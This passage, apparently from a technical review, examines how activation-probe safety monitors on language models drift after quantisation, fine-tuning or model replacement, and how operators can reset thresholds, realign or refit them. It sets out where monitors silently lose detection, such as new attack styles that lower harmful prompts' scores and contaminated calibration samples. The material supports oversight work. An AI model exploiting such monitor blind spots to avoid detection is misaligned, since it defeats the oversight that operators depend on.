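To get a false positive rate of 1%, a deployer can run 1,000 recent harmless requests through the current model, sort the probe's scores and use the tenth-highest as the new threshold. If the requests are independent and typical of current traffic, the true rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% with 95% confidence. With 5,000 requests and the fiftieth-highest score, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

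Moving the threshold by the change in the average score, instead of sorting the scores, may not restore the false positive rate, because the spread may have changed as well. Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33. If the mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the false positive rate goes from 1% to 6.4%. Raising the threshold by 0.5 lowers it only to 2.6%.

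Shire and Kim looked at 120 combinations where the false positive rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5. The change in the mean alone predicted the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 for 32 of them, and the mean and spread together did so for 103.

The sample has to be harmless. Reviewers don't need to read all of it, because only the highest scores affect the threshold. They can read down from the highest score, remove any harmful requests and stop once they have found ten harmless ones. Harmful requests left in the sample can set the threshold too high. When Shire and Kim put the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts into a sample of 1,000, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

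Adjusting the threshold to keep the flagged share of all traffic constant is not safe either. In the same study, when the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% under this rule, the additional harmful prompts pushed the threshold up and detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

Even a perfect sample of harmless requests can't show how many harmful ones a probe misses. Suppose harmful requests score an average of 3 standard deviations above harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe catches 75% of them. If a new style of attack lowers that average to 1 standard deviation, the probe catches only 9%, while the harmless scores, the threshold and the false positive rate stay the same.

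Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts in nine comparisons, and each time the average false positive rate came within 2% of its target. But detection at that rate still fell after the update from base to instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, from 40% to 35% on one dataset and from 71% to 63% on another.

Fewer alarms can also mean that detection has got worse. The update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model halved detection, but it also cut false positives to about a twentieth of their earlier rate. An operator without labelled harmful prompts might have mistaken the drop in alarms for an improvement.

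### Reusing a probe after a model update

Tsatsos found that probes on base models kept their AUROC on later versions although the direction between safe and unsafe prompts turned by up to 35 degrees. Under the cosine rule, which assumes equal variation in all directions, a turn of 35 degrees multiplies the separation between the classes by 0.82. A separation of 3 standard deviations becomes 2.46, and

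$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 0.98 \quad\text{becomes}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.46}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 0.96.$$

A small loss of AUROC near the top of the scale can matter a great deal to a deployer who needs few false alarms. Here, the share of harmful cases caught at a 1% false positive rate falls from 75% to 55%.

Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most of these had turned by similar amounts in the reasoning models, so the turn was also not specific to safety.

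Thresholds carried over badly between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the fitting dataset, caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, an independent set. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged more of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the reasoning models (38–68%) than on the base models (29–42%). Part of this problem comes from the original probe, which reacts to alarming wording, so adjusting for the model update will not remove that part.

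Other updates damage the ranking more. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied twelve kinds of update to the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43%, and QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantised model, in 54%. The table pools all the updates, and its fourth column gives the change in the share of positive cases caught at a 1% false positive rate.

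| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in share caught | Cases that lost 0.05 AUROC or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

The high-stakes probes are a real example of the geometry above. They typically lost little AUROC but caught 12 percentage points fewer of the cases. The most stable probes used XSTest. Tsatsos used the same dataset, which may partly explain that study's reassuring result.

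Duan's losses are also much larger than those of Shire and Kim, who saw AUROC change by less than 0.006 in all 18 of their main comparisons. Duan used only the last prompt token and pooled six layers, while Shire and Kim averaged over tokens at the layer that had worked best before the update. Either difference could contribute to the gap, but nobody has tested them separately.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

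A refit usually works. In 42 cases that Duan checked, it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. If the labels describe the prompts, the developer can reuse them and run the old prompts through the new model. If they describe the model's answers, such as whether an answer is correct, the new model's answers need new labels.

Realignment is an easier repair. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, finds a matrix $A$ that maps the new states as closely as possible onto the old ones, and scores new text with $w \cdot (A h_{\text{new}}) + b$. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in Duan's test by a lenient criterion, which required either recovering half the loss or reaching an AUROC of 0.70. However, probes for personal information, which originally scored 0.855, returned to 0.853–0.861.

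After realignment, a probe's old threshold doesn't reliably give the intended false positive rate. Shire and Kim tested two ways of fitting the map in 27 comparisons. The false positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 comparisons with one method and in 13 with the other. A developer should therefore reset a probe's threshold after realigning it.

### Describing states by their similarity to examples

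Realignment needs a new map for each model. Bakker and Louizos, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the map by describing each state through its angles to a fixed list of example texts, which they call anchors. They join a text's hidden states from all layers into one long vector $g(x)$ and compute

$$R(x) = \bigl(\angle(g(x), g(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \angle(g(x), g(a_k))\bigr)$$

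for anchors $a_1$ to $a_k$. The probe reads these $k$ angles, so it fits models of any width or depth. A new model only has to process the anchors once, without labels.

Suppose a state points at 20 degrees and two anchors point at 0 and 90 degrees. The state is described by its angles to the anchors, (20, 70). If a new model rotates everything by 35 degrees, the state points at 55 and the anchors at 35 and 125. The description is still (20, 70), but a probe on the original coordinates would receive different numbers. The method fails if the new model changes how texts relate to one another.

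The table shows AUROC averaged over several target models, with 300 anchors for questions and mathematics and 600 for safety. For the last column, the researchers picked the probe that transferred best among the other models, without using labels from the target model.

| Task | Ordinary probe, fitted on target | Anchor probe, fitted on target | Anchor probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
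| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Bakker and Louizos summarise this as retaining at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC. That is impressive for models trained by different companies, especially since ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance. But this measure understates the loss. On BeaverTails, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 5% to 14%.

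The failures are also hard to predict. On TruthfulQA, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B performed close to chance, although a probe fitted on that model did well. A transferred probe for correct MATH solutions scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one fitted on that model scored 0.79. Transferred safety probes scored only 0.58 to 0.73 on GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-12B, though the BeaverTails figures are based on very few unsafe answers.

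Anchor probes held up better than ordinary ones after the model they were fitted on was fine-tuned. They seem most useful when new labels are expensive or the old data can't be shared. A developer who can rerun labelled prompts should probably just refit the probe.

### When to refit

A drift alarm alone doesn't justify refitting, because a new threshold may be enough or nothing may be wrong. The table gives a reasonable starting policy.

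| Event | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised model | Count stored harmless prompts above the threshold and spot-check harmful ones | Usually at most a new threshold |
| Fine-tuned or new model | Rerun all labelled prompts, harmful ones included | New threshold if the ranking held, otherwise realign or refit |
| Drift alarm, same model | Label a sample of recent requests | Refit if the ranking fell and a refitted probe does better |
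| Missed attack | Write variations of it and count the misses | Add them to the fitting data and refit |
| New definition of harm | Relabel old examples | Refit |

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) automates a similar order of repairs. It uses no labels to estimate whether a safety classifier's verdicts are correct. When traffic shifts, it repairs a small correcting layer, and it fine-tunes the classifier only if that repair fails within its labelling budget. In a cascade, both thresholds have to be reset, or the number of cases sent to the language model will drift. Reward models need refitting on a schedule because training against them keeps changing the answers they score.

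Refitting a probe after a model update can be worthwhile even if the old probe still works, because a new probe may be more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for truth made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, regardless of the number of labels.

Refitting a probe doesn't always improve it, though. On OR-Bench, Tsatsos's refitted probe for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.815, against 0.755 for the one carried over from the base model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the refitted probe scored 0.735 and the old one 0.763. Before replacing an old probe, a developer should therefore compare it with the refitted one on data that neither was fitted on.
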